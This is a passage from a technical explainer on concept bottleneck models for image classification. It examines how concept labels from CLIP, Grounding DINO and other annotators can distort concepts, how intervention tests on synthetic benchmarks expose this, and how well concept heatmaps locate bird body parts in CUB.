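VLG-CBM instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase as a search term. A language model lists concepts that might distinguish the classes, and the detector draws boxes around whatever it finds and gives each box a confidence score. The label is 1 if at least one box for the concept exceeds a confidence threshold, and 0 otherwise. A concept that Grounding DINO misses therefore gets the same label as one that is absent, whereas CLIP gives every photograph some score for every concept. A third method asks a model that can chat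 about images a question such as "Is a white throat present?" and uses the probability of the answer "yes".

### When a concept projection is faithful

The concept projection is the layer that turns features into concept scores. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the projection with weights $\theta$, $f(x)$ the feature vector, $c^*(x)$ the true concept labels and $L$ a loss that grows with the error. The average loss on the task's own images is

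$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L\big(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c^*(x)\big)\big].$$

Schmalwasser and colleagues call the projection faithful if its weights minimize $J$, which means it is as good as one trained on correct labels for the task's images.

This standard of faithfulness is relative to what the features contain. If a bird network's features hold no information about leg colour, the best possible projection for "black legs" outputs only how common black legs are, and it still counts as faithful. Faithfulness in this sense describes how the analyst obtained the concept vectors, so the analyst still has to test whether the concept is detectable in the features.

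### A bound for borrowed images

For borrowed images, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound by Ben-David and colleagues from the theory of learning across datasets. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it reads

$$R_{\text{task}} \;\le\; R_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P_{\text{aux}}, P_{\text{task}}) + \lambda.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the concept error on the task's images, and nobody can measure it without labels. $R_{\text{aux}}$ is the concept error on the borrowed images, which have labels.

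The divergence $d$ measures how much the two collections differ, based on how often candidate concept classifiers disagree on each. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between a pair's rate of disagreement on the borrowed images and its rate on the task's images. If two candidates for "striped" agree on all of Broden but disagree on a third of the bird photographs, Broden gives no way to choose between them, and the wrong choice could increase the error rate on birds by as much as 33 percentage points.

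The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single projection can reach on both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible and assume covariate shift, meaning that the two collections contain different kinds of pictures but a given picture would get the same concept label in either. That assumption keeps the labels consistent, but $\lambda$ also depends on the features. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when they came from different collections. In such a case, it's unclear whether any one direction works well for both.

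To estimate $d$, one trains a linear classifier to tell the two collections apart from their features. If $e$ is its error on new images, then

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A classifier that can only guess has $e = 0.5$, which gives $\hat d = 0$. One that never errs gives $\hat d = 2$. With $e = 0.1$ the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. (It can come out slightly negative, for example −0.04 when $e$ is 0.51.)

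If the concept error on the borrowed images is 0.02 and $\lambda$ is zero, this estimate gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82, which is worse than tossing a coin and so guarantees nothing. With $e = 0.45$, the bound is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, which is informative. The estimate can also be too low, because a linear classifier has a single flat boundary and the region where two linear classifiers disagree usually has two. So the bound is mainly useful for ranking concept collections.

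The estimated divergence worked well for ranking. On Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues used each of four sets of images both as the source of the concepts and as the target. The estimated divergence had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual generalisation error, which they define as the absolute difference between a concept classifier's error on the target and its error on its own training collection. Some of this correlation is to be expected, since four of the sixteen pairs match a set with itself, and both quantities are close to zero there. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task, so anyone with unlabelled task images can compute it before relying on a concept set.

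They repeated this with CUB and Broden and found a correlation above 0.85. I would put less weight on that number if its direction didn't agree with the Elements result.

Two datasets give only four pairs, and their concepts match loosely, with "bill" changed to "beak" and "upperparts" to "body". The training sets also took positive examples from one dataset and negative examples from the other, to imitate an analyst who has no positive labels for the task. A classifier can separate Broden's beaks from CUB's photographs by the general look of each dataset without learning about beaks, so this design may explain part of the error.

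### Why some label errors cancel

Surrogate labels describe the task's own images, so they avoid the shift between datasets. But the labelling model can make mistakes, and the danger depends on how those mistakes relate to the features.

Consider one concept. Let $\hat c(x)$ be the projection's prediction, $\tilde c(x)$ the surrogate label and $f_j(x)$ the value of channel $j$. With squared error, or with cross-entropy and the usual sigmoid output, training stops when

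$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)\, f_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every channel } j.$$

A faithful projection would satisfy the same equation with $c^*$ in place of $\tilde c$. To see how far the trained projection is from that, write $\hat c - c^*$ as $(\hat c - \tilde c) + (\tilde c - c^*)$. The first part averages to zero by the equation above, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c^*)\, f_j\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, f_j\big], \qquad \delta = \tilde c - c^*.$$

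So the projection is faithful exactly when the product of the label error $\delta$ and each channel averages to zero over the images. Perfect labels satisfy this, and so do wrong labels whose errors are unrelated to the features.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any image containing water as a boat. Four hypothetical photographs illustrate the problem: a boat on water, empty water, a boat in a shed and an empty field. One channel responds to water, with values 1, 1, 0, 0, and another to hulls, with values 1, 0, 1, 0. The true labels for "boat" are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the surrogate labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the errors (surrogate minus true) are 0, 1, −1, 0. The errors average 0.25 when multiplied by the water channel and −0.25 when multiplied by the hull channel. The linear layer fits the surrogate labels perfectly by using only the water channel, and training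 on more photographs of the same kind would not correct this.

If the labelling model instead gave graded labels that were randomly 0.2 too high or too low, the errors would average zero for each kind of photograph. Their products with each of the two channels would also average zero, and with enough images the layer would learn to base its output on the hulls.

Yes-or-no labels are less tidy, because the error for a concept that is present can only be negative. Flip each label with probability 0.25, and the error averages −0.25 where there is a boat and +0.25 where there is none. Its product with the hull channel then averages −0.125, so random flips do not strictly meet the condition. They are nearly harmless for a different reason. With flip probability $q$, the average label is

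$$q + (1 - 2q)\,c^*(x).$$

For a least-squares fit with an offset, the new fit is therefore $q$ plus $(1-2q)$ times the old one. With $q = 0.25$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.35. Every image stays on the same side of one half and the order of the images doesn't change until $q$ reaches 0.5, when every score becomes 0.5 and the concept is lost.

### The oracle test on Elements

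The true concepts in Elements are known, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could check all of this directly. They trained the underlying network on images with several objects and had the post-hoc CBM classify images with a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

Their oracle test replaces the trained final classifier with the fixed rule, which can't compensate for bad concept scores. They also measured each concept vector's cosine similarity with a reference vector fitted to the full task training set with true labels. All figures in the table are averages, and the best possible value is 1.

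| Source of the concepts | Cosine with reference | Concept accuracy, training data | Concept accuracy, task images | Trained classifier | Oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
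| Visually unlike images | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP labels | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, but the oracle rule's accuracy ranges from perfect down to 0.04, barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing among 36 classes. Comparing the eight models on class accuracy alone would miss this difference.

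High accuracy on the training data does not guarantee that a concept vector is reliable either. Vectors learned from images that looked different were 98 per cent accurate on those images, and a test on held-out images from the same collection would not have revealed a problem.

Concept accuracy on the task images is hard to interpret because the table gives no base rate. Each object has one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent. Always answering "absent" would be right for 70 per cent of the labels if the task uses 10 concepts (four colours, three shapes and three textures would fit its 36 classes), and for 79 per cent if it uses all 14 concepts in the full dataset. The 0.77 for visually unlike images may therefore be no better than a constant answer.

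In the second row, concept accuracy is only 0.70, but the oracle result is 0.99. If the average concept accuracy is 70 per cent, at most 70 per cent of the images can have every concept right, so the oracle rule must be using the graded scores and not only the yes-or-no predictions. The threshold is probably misplaced. The vector for "red" came from images full of red objects, so an image with a single red object probably scores below the threshold for red, but still higher for red than for blue or green, which is enough to pick the class.

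### Why the cosine is a poor test

With random label noise, the concepts are 98 per cent accurate and the oracle rule works, yet the vectors are nearly at right angles to the reference. The flipped labels themselves can't explain this, because they shorten the best-fit vector without changing its direction.

Redundant features could make two concept vectors dissimilar even if they score every task image identically. Suppose a network has two channels and the second is silent on every task image, so all feature vectors have the form $(z, 0)$. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 50) then give identical scores on every task image, but their cosine similarity is 1/√2501, or 0.02. The 50 never affects the loss, so training leaves that weight at its initial value. Real channels are rarely silent, but a large layer can have many directions along which the features hardly vary, and differences in training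 method can give the concept vectors arbitrary values along them.

A comparison of scores avoids the problem. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features on the task images, the correlation between the scores from a vector $v$ and those from the reference $v^*$ is

$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma\, v^*}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma\, v)\,(v^{*\top} \Sigma\, v^*)}}.$$

In the example this is 1. A high plain cosine can also mislead. The vectors with the highest cosine in the table, 0.97, put 30 per cent of the concept labels on the wrong side of the boundary. A high cosine suggests that the direction is right but doesn't test the threshold, and a low cosine may be uninformative.

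### Why Grounding DINO fails the oracle test

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the average size of the errors in surrogate labels and the correlation of those errors with the network's channels. They expect the labels to cause problems when both are large, and suggest using the correlation to rank imperfect labelling models. On Elements, the average absolute correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO ranks best because its correlation is lowest, and it also has the highest concept accuracy, at 0.85, but its oracle result is by far the worst of the three.

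The differences between the correlations are small, but a low average could hide severe failures. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggled to detect many of the other concepts, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural photographs. With four colours, three shapes and three textures, all equally common, a projection that recognised only those two concepts and answered "absent" for everything else would get about 76 per cent of the concept labels right. An oracle rule that guessed among the remaining possibilities would get the colour right half of the time, the shape two-thirds of the time and the texture one-third of the time, and so the class right for only 11 per cent of the images. Because classes depend on combinations of concepts, a few concepts that fail completely do more harm than the same number of errors spread evenly.

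Averaging over channels also dilutes the correlation. If the labels never mark anything as red, the error for "red" is minus the true label. This error is completely systematic, but it correlates only with channels that respond to red, and most channels may not.

The correlation also leaves out part of what the derivation requires. The condition concerns the average product of error and channel, which splits into

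$$\mathbb{E}[\delta f_j] = \operatorname{Cov}(\delta, f_j) + \mathbb{E}[\delta]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j].$$

A correlation measures only the covariance. A labelling model that misses concepts much more often than it invents them has a negative average error, and channels whose negative values are set to zero have a positive average, so the second term, the product of these averages, isn't zero. An offset in the projection can absorb the average error, but the projection in Schmalwasser and colleagues' derivation has none.

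None of these explanations has been confirmed for Grounding DINO, and the table alone isn't enough to tell them apart. But they are a reason to report each concept's errors before averaging, and to count missed and invented concepts separately.

### Label errors on birds

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared surrogate labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO with the human annotations for the first 50 concepts in CUB. Each model's errors had many statistically significant correlations with the network's channels. When they instead flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random, they found no more significant correlations than expected from false positives.

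Even weak correlations can be statistically significant here. With 50 concepts, 512 channels and, say, all 5,994 training photographs, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant even after correction for the number of tests. The human labels are also an unreliable reference. If every photograph of a species was given the same labels, a model that correctly detected the pale throat of a female redstart would be marked wrong, and that error would correlate with every channel that responds to grey and olive plumage. The result makes it likely that machine labels for birds have systematic errors, but it doesn't show how much these errors distort the concepts.

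### Correcting the concepts

If a concept score measures the concept it is named after, correcting a wrong score should improve the prediction. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built synthetic benchmarks that let them test this. They counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020. Of these, 72 used CUB, a dataset for which nobody knows the true rule linking concepts to classes or how many labels are wrong.

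Their main benchmark consists of drawings of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A rule with known weights determines the type from the robot's body parts. Pointy feet, for example, count more towards "Glorp" than a round head does, and knees count against it. The researchers can therefore change the list of concepts, the quality of the labels or the resolution of the images, one at a time.

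They trained CBMs with concepts from several sources, then corrected the concepts on robots where a correction seemed likely to change the prediction. They repeated the comparison on two real datasets: skin lesions from Derm7pt, with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, and the first 25 species of CUB, with per-image labels. The machine-labelled models in these comparisons were label-free CBMs. The figures are percentages of correct class predictions.

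| Dataset | Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | The rule's own concepts | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Robots | Concepts listed from a sample of robots | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Robots | The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Robots | Concepts written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Robots | Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |
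| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Derm7pt | Label-free | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| CUB, 25 species | Human annotators | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| CUB, 25 species | Label-free | 84.8 | 44.5 |

Correcting concepts helped every model trained with human or true labels and hurt every model trained with machine-made ones. On Derm7pt, the loss was larger when only some concepts were corrected, and the label-free model fell to 60.0 per cent after corrections to up to two concepts per image. On CUB, the label-free model started 45 points ahead of the model trained on raw labels and ended 26 points behind it. That comparison comes from a single training run, and the raw labels are noisy, which limits the model trained on them.

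However, a correction both supplies a new value and replaces a finely graded score with a standard one (in the label-free CBM, the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's training scores). Skirzyński and colleagues separated these effects by "correcting" each model with its own yes-or-no answers, which replaced the scores without changing any answer. On the robots concerned, this lowered accuracy by 11.3 points with CLIP's labels, compared with 14.7 points for true corrections. With the language model's concepts, accuracy fell by 7.8 points either way. The CBM with the rule's own concepts lost nothing from its own answers and gained 25.4 points from the true ones. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing the gradations, as one would expect if the models depend on leakage.

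Good labels don't help if the list of concepts is incomplete. The robots have ten kinds of feet, but the training sample contained only six, and the second list in the table has a separate concept for each of those six instead of a single concept for pointy feet. The other kinds appear on 40 per cent of the test robots, for which all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent. Even with every concept corrected, the model's predictions were right for only 77 per cent of these robots, compared with 92 per cent of the others. A list of concepts drawn from a different collection of images could be incomplete in the same way.

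A second benchmark shows how small concept errors add up. The CBM has to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold. When the researchers lowered the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 92.3 per cent, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25.4 to 58.7 per cent. The CBM had to defer to a person whenever it was too unsure to meet a target of 99 per cent accuracy, and the share of boards it could decide alone fell from 79.8 to 58.8 per cent.

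### Newer models as annotators

These problems persisted with a newer multimodal model than CLIP, which dates from 2021. Skirzyński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, correct the robots' concepts, and compared it with a simulated expert who was right 80 per cent of the time on every concept. Gemini was also right about 80 per cent of the time overall, but with the rule's own concepts and the list drawn from a sample, its corrections recovered only 11 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42 per cent for the expert's.

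Gemini's answers about knees explain the difference. They were right half of the time, no better than chance, and knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the expert's and Gemini's answers for knees alone, the results swapped as well. With at most one correction per robot, the CBM with the rule's own concepts reached 88.6 per cent with the expert's corrections and 83.9 per cent with Gemini's. It reached 88.5 per cent with Gemini's corrections when the expert supplied the answers about knees. If an annotator labels training images at chance on a balanced concept, then $q = 0.5$ and the labels carry no information about that concept, however many images one adds.

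Part of the trouble may be that a name alone doesn't specify what the model should look for. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives the annotating model reference images along with names such as "rufous crown" or "small nevus". This generally improved agreement with CUB's human labels, although the paper warns that those labels are too noisy to measure the true quality of the annotations. Reference images can also introduce systematic errors. If several share an irrelevant feature, the model may treat it as part of the concept.

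Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, accept that some labels will be wrong. They measure each label's uncertainty, with guarantees that don't depend on the distribution of the data, and take it into account in training. This should help where the annotating model is unsure. But these guarantees usually hold on average, so they can be met even if the method fails on one concept, such as the robots' knees.

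Checking each concept separately doesn't take many human labels. With 100 task images, half of them showing the concept, an annotator no better than chance would typically score between 40 and 60 per cent, low enough to distinguish it from one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

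## Whether a concept is read from the right part of the image

A concept vector can separate black-throated birds from others in new photographs even when its score comes from the back, the head or the whole outline of the bird. Correct labels don't reveal this because they record only whether the throat is black. Checking the location requires a map of the concept score across the image and a record of where the throat is.

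### From feature maps to a concept map

Aysel and colleagues make such maps by a method they call concept activation mapping. It uses the feature maps before averaging, while they still have a layout. One multiplies each feature map by the concept vector's entry for that channel, adds up the results and divides by the number of channels $d$:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\,E_{ik},$$

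where $E_{ik}$ is feature map $k$ of image $i$ and $c_{jk}$ is entry $k$ of the vector for concept $j$. The result is a small grid, which they enlarge to the size of the photograph and lay over it as a heatmap.

In the toy network, the red-crown vector is (1, −0.5), so the map is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

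The top left corner raises the red-crown score and the bottom row lowers it. The four values average 0.25, which is the concept score of 0.5 divided by the two channels. This holds for any image and concept, because averaging a weighted sum gives the same result as weighting the averages:

$$\operatorname{mean}(F_{ij}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}\operatorname{mean}(E_{ik}) = \frac{\hat u_{ij}}{d}.$$

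The map is therefore an exact breakdown of the concept score by grid cell.

Other methods use nearly the same weighted sum. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) takes the difference between the average activations of concept images and random images as its concept vector, then averages that vector over positions to get one weight per channel. *ConEx* (2026) sets negative values to zero and rescales the map to make it comparable across concepts and images. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) locates concepts with Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method that weights each feature map by the average gradient of the output with respect to it. For a post-hoc CBM, the gradient of the concept score is the same in every cell of a channel and proportional to $c_{jk}$. Grad-CAM at this layer therefore produces the same map as the weighted sum, up to scale and with negative values removed, so agreement between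 the two would not confirm either map.

*Probing the Probes* adds an equal share of the concept's linear classifier's offset to each cell of the map, so that the cells sum to the classifier's full output. Without the offset, a map can be positive everywhere even when the classifier labels the concept absent.

### From grid cells to pixels

A bright patch in the heatmap can depend on pixels outside it, though viewers who see the map on top of a photograph will take the patch to mean that the pixels underneath produced the score. ResNet-18 turns the usual 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels once the map is enlarged. But the value in a cell depends on its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, and Saralajew and colleagues note that the receptive fields of networks like ResNet-18 extend over most or all of the image.

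A map can therefore mislead whether or not it peaks on the right part of the image. If a late filter were active in the bottom right cell whenever the throat, in the top left, was black, the map for "black throat" would peak in the bottom right corner even though the score depended only on the throat. If a filter were instead active in the cell over the throat whenever most of the plumage was black, the map would peak on the throat even though the score depended on the plumage as a whole.

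Training does little to prevent either case, because averaging discards the position of each value. However, each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the pixels near a cell usually affect it most. Heatmaps are therefore often roughly right, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

In *Probing the Probes*, maps for "building" often had a misplaced bright spot in an upper corner of the picture. The suggested cause is padding, the border of zeros that a network adds around each grid before it applies a filter. The border makes edge cells different from the rest, so the network can register absolute position. Sky, as a sign of an outdoor scene, is a less likely cause, because a sky detector should have lit up the whole sky and only one position was bright. Vectors with a single weight per channel, like those of a post-hoc CBM, were much less prone to such spots but not immune.

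### Measures of location and the annotation they need

If someone has outlined the concept in every test image, one can compare the outline with the most active region of the map. Let $M$ be the set of pixels inside the outline (the segmentation mask) and $\Omega$ the active region. The usual measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\#(\Omega \cap M)}{\#(\Omega \cup M)}.$$

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, used outlined images to match individual neurons, rather than concept vectors, to objects, parts and textures. It required a large collection of images with detailed labels, which Aysel and colleagues give as one reason researchers turned to concept vectors.

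Overlap scores also penalise coarse maps. If a beak covers 2 per cent of the image and the active region covers about 8.3 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.02 / 0.083, or 0.24, even when the region contains the whole beak.

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, use a measure that needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's positive values that fall inside the mask:

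$$\mu = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} \max(0, F_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, F_p)}.$$

Motzkus and colleagues applied it to two object detectors, with concepts such as "wheel" and "eye" from Broden's outlined images. They traced the evidence back to pixels by layer-wise relevance propagation instead of enlarging a grid. This method works backwards from the network's output, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. At a chosen layer, Motzkus and colleagues kept only the relevance along the concept vector and passed that back to the image.

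For concept vectors fitted by a linear classifier, accuracy on held-out images did not track the share inside the mask from layer to layer. It did for Net2Vec, a method that fits the concept's weights to the masks. A vector's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it responds to the right part of the image, at least for these detectors.

The attribution share also needs a baseline. A map with the same positive value everywhere has a share equal to the fraction of the picture that the mask covers. A share of 10 per cent is therefore five times the baseline for a beak that covers 2 per cent of the picture, while 50 per cent only matches the baseline for a building that covers half of it. The share also changes with the classifier's offset. In the toy map for red crown, the top left corner has 100 per cent of the positive values. An offset that adds 1 to every cell gives (3, 1) in the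 top row and (0.5, 0.5) in the bottom row, which lowers the corner's share to 60 per cent even though the cells rank in the same order.

*Probing the Probes* reports an average share of 18.6 per cent for ordinary concept vectors with one weight per channel, over 148 kinds of object, but gives no average mask size to compare it with. Vectors trained to reproduce the masks are a better comparison, and they reached only 22.5 per cent, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that a vector has missed its concept. Small objects and a coarse grid probably keep the share low for any vector.

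CUB has no outline for each concept, only one point for each body part, and the concept location metric is designed for labels of that kind. For the top $l$ concepts in an explanation, it is

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}\left[\,p_{i q_{is}} \in \Omega_{i q_{is}}\,\right],$$

where $q_{is}$ is the concept ranked in place $s$, $p_{ij}$ is the annotated centre of concept $j$ in image $i$, and $\Omega_{ij}$ is the most active region of its map. Aysel and colleagues fix the size of this region in advance at one, three or six twelfths of the image. The reasoning is that there are 12 body parts and each takes up very roughly a twelfth. Only the order of the pixels matters, so an offset has no effect.

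### Results on CUB

Aysel and colleagues applied the metric to the same post-hoc CBM whose top-ranked concepts were absent from about half of the photographs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the part's centre fell in the most active region for the top-ranked concept. The last column gives the percentage expected for a randomly placed region of the same size.

| Size of the region | Ranked by weight | Ranked by score | Ranked by contribution | Random region |
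|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 1/4 of the image | 29.6 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| 1/2 of the image | 52.3 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

For the top five concepts by contribution, the figures are 12.9, 31.8 and 53.9 per cent, which is closer still to chance.

Aysel and colleagues stress that the centre lies outside the region 41 per cent of the time even when the region is half of the image. A random half would miss it 50 per cent of the time, so the map is 9 points better than chance, and 5 points better with the smallest region. The sampling error is about 1 point if the photographs count as independent cases, so the maps beat a random region, but not by much.

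The printed heatmaps show two kinds of failure. The map for "grey leg" on a white-breasted nuthatch covers the bird's whole body, and a map for "blue crown" peaks near a leg. A map that covers the whole bird will often include the right point once the region is large enough, so a result above chance might show only that the maps highlight the bird.

### Baselines that know nothing about the concept

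A random region is a weak baseline, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture. A map that marked the same central rectangle in every photograph could do better, depending on how the part centres are spread. If they were spread evenly over a centred rectangle with three-quarters of the image's area, this constant map would be right 11.1, 33.3 and 66.7 per cent of the time for the three region sizes, about as often as the post-hoc CBM. If they were spread evenly over a centred rectangle with half the image's area, it would be right 16.7, 50 and 100 per cent of the time, much more often than the model.

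Aysel and colleagues report no such baseline, though anyone with CUB's part coordinates could compute it without running a network. Until someone does, we can't tell from the figures whether the maps locate even the bird better than the photo's framing alone would.

Another comparison is a map that always marks the bird's head. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found that heatmaps for a bird classifier's output almost always pointed to the head or upper body, whatever the bird. Of the 89 concepts in the location test, 35 belong to the beak, crown, forehead, eye, nape or throat. If all 89 came up equally often and the head fitted inside the region, always marking the head would be right 39 per cent of the time. The post-hoc CBM scores far lower, at 13.3 per cent with the smallest region,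 so its maps probably don't peak on the head most of the time.

One can measure how much of a result is specific to a concept by swapping the maps. For each photograph, a tester checks whether the centre of the throat falls in the active region of the map for "black throat", then checks the same point against the maps for leg, wing and tail concepts. If the "black throat" map contains the point 13 per cent of the time and the others contain it 12 per cent of the time, only 1 percentage point is specific to the concept. This comparison controls for the framing of the photograph, the size of the bird and any general tendency of the maps to follow the body.

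### One point for each body part

CUB's points mark body parts, so Aysel and colleagues had to match each concept to a part. "Hooked seabird beak" goes with the beak and "solid wing" with the wing. They left out 23 of the 112 concepts, such as "small size" and "mainly yellow", because these describe the whole bird. Of the remaining 89, 14 belong to the tail, 12 to the wing and only one to the eye.

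The matching can count correct maps as wrong and wrong maps as correct. A wing is long, so a map that peaks on the wingtip correctly locates "striped wing" but may miss the wing's centre point. The upper and under sides of the tail share a single point. The throat, beak, eye and forehead often lie so close together that one or two cells of the 7 by 7 grid cover them all. The smallest region has the area of about four cells, or a square 65 pixels wide, so a map that peaks on the beak can easily be counted as correct for the throat, although the metric can still distinguish the head from the tail.

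Separate results for each body part would show these errors. The published averages combine large and small parts and weight each part by how often its concepts rank at the top.

### Concepts that count because they are absent

A map for "white throat" that peaks on a redstart's black throat passes the location metric, because every visible throat has a centre point, whatever its colour. Aysel and colleagues don't say whether they left out concepts that were absent from an image.

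The opposite error is also possible. In the toy network, the map for "white throat" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the throat is in the top left corner and is black. The map's low value there is correct and makes the white-throat score negative. If the weight for the species is also negative, this corner makes "white throat" count in the species' favour. But the metric records a failure because the map is most active in the bottom row.

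Multiplying the map by the concept's weight corrects this. With a weight of −1 for species A, the top left corner becomes +2 and the bottom row −0.2, so the map peaks where the contribution comes from. Without that correction, a model that made good use of absent concepts could do worse than a random region. This may partly explain the weak result for contributions, though the ranking by score, which favours concepts with high positive scores, does only slightly better with the smallest region.

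### A bad concept or a bad map

When the map for "blue crown" peaks near a leg, the concept vector may depend on the leg, or the map may show the evidence in the wrong place. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether weighting the feature maps captures a concept's location correctly, and they call the comparison with the part centres a best guess. The post-hoc CBM was never designed to produce such maps. Their own earlier system tied each feature map to one concept, which kept the locations of different concepts from mixing. They still consider the post-hoc CBM's maps as fair an estimate of position as they can make.

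Motzkus and colleagues trace the score back to pixels, which avoids the crude step of enlarging the grid. But relevance propagation has several rules for dividing relevance among a neuron's inputs, and each can give a different heatmap for the same network. Motzkus and colleagues therefore also removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the effect on the detector's output. Removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score more than removing random ones, which is some evidence that the heatmaps follow the network's computation.

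### Randomising the network

A heatmap can look convincing even when it doesn't reflect what the network learned. For example, an edge detector outlines a bird, and a viewer may mistake the outline for an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps barely change, the method that produced them can't reveal what the network learned. A second test compares heatmaps from a network trained on shuffled class labels with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

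Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharp and attractive pictures, failed both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists them as independent of the model's weights and training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) checks the heatmaps of a new image classifier by randomising its weights layer by layer, and the heatmaps changed a lot.

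*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of these tests depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object, since there is nothing else to highlight. The alternative is to put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and train one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good heatmap method should then mark a different object for each network. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure may have been due more to the pictures than to the method.

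Most CUB photographs show a single object, so the lesson is relevant to concept maps. In a trained bird classifier, cells over the bird tend to have higher activations than cells over sky or leaves. Any vector with mostly positive weights will then produce a map that peaks somewhere on the bird, whichever concept the vector is named after. Two of the controls for probes, shuffled concept labels and a network with random weights, would also measure this effect.

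If either control put the part centre in the top twelfth of the image 13 per cent of the time, the published figure would be no evidence that the vectors locate their concepts. Even if the maps passed both controls, they could be wrong, because a map can depend on the weights and still put the evidence in the wrong cell.

### Small patches

One way to remove the doubt about the map is to use a network in which each cell depends on only a small part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet-33, where each cell depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Their model's concept score is the highest value at any position, so they can trace it exactly to one patch. For example, they can tell if the score for "striped wing" came from a patch on the head.

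They counted a location as correct if it lay within 15 per cent of the diagonal of the box around the bird from the annotated part. They included only cases in which the concept was present, the model had predicted it and the part was visible. With class-level labels, the model located 80 per cent of head concepts correctly but only 18 per cent of body concepts. With image-level labels, the figures were 59 per cent for the head, 46 for the body, 8 for the tail and 4 for the legs.

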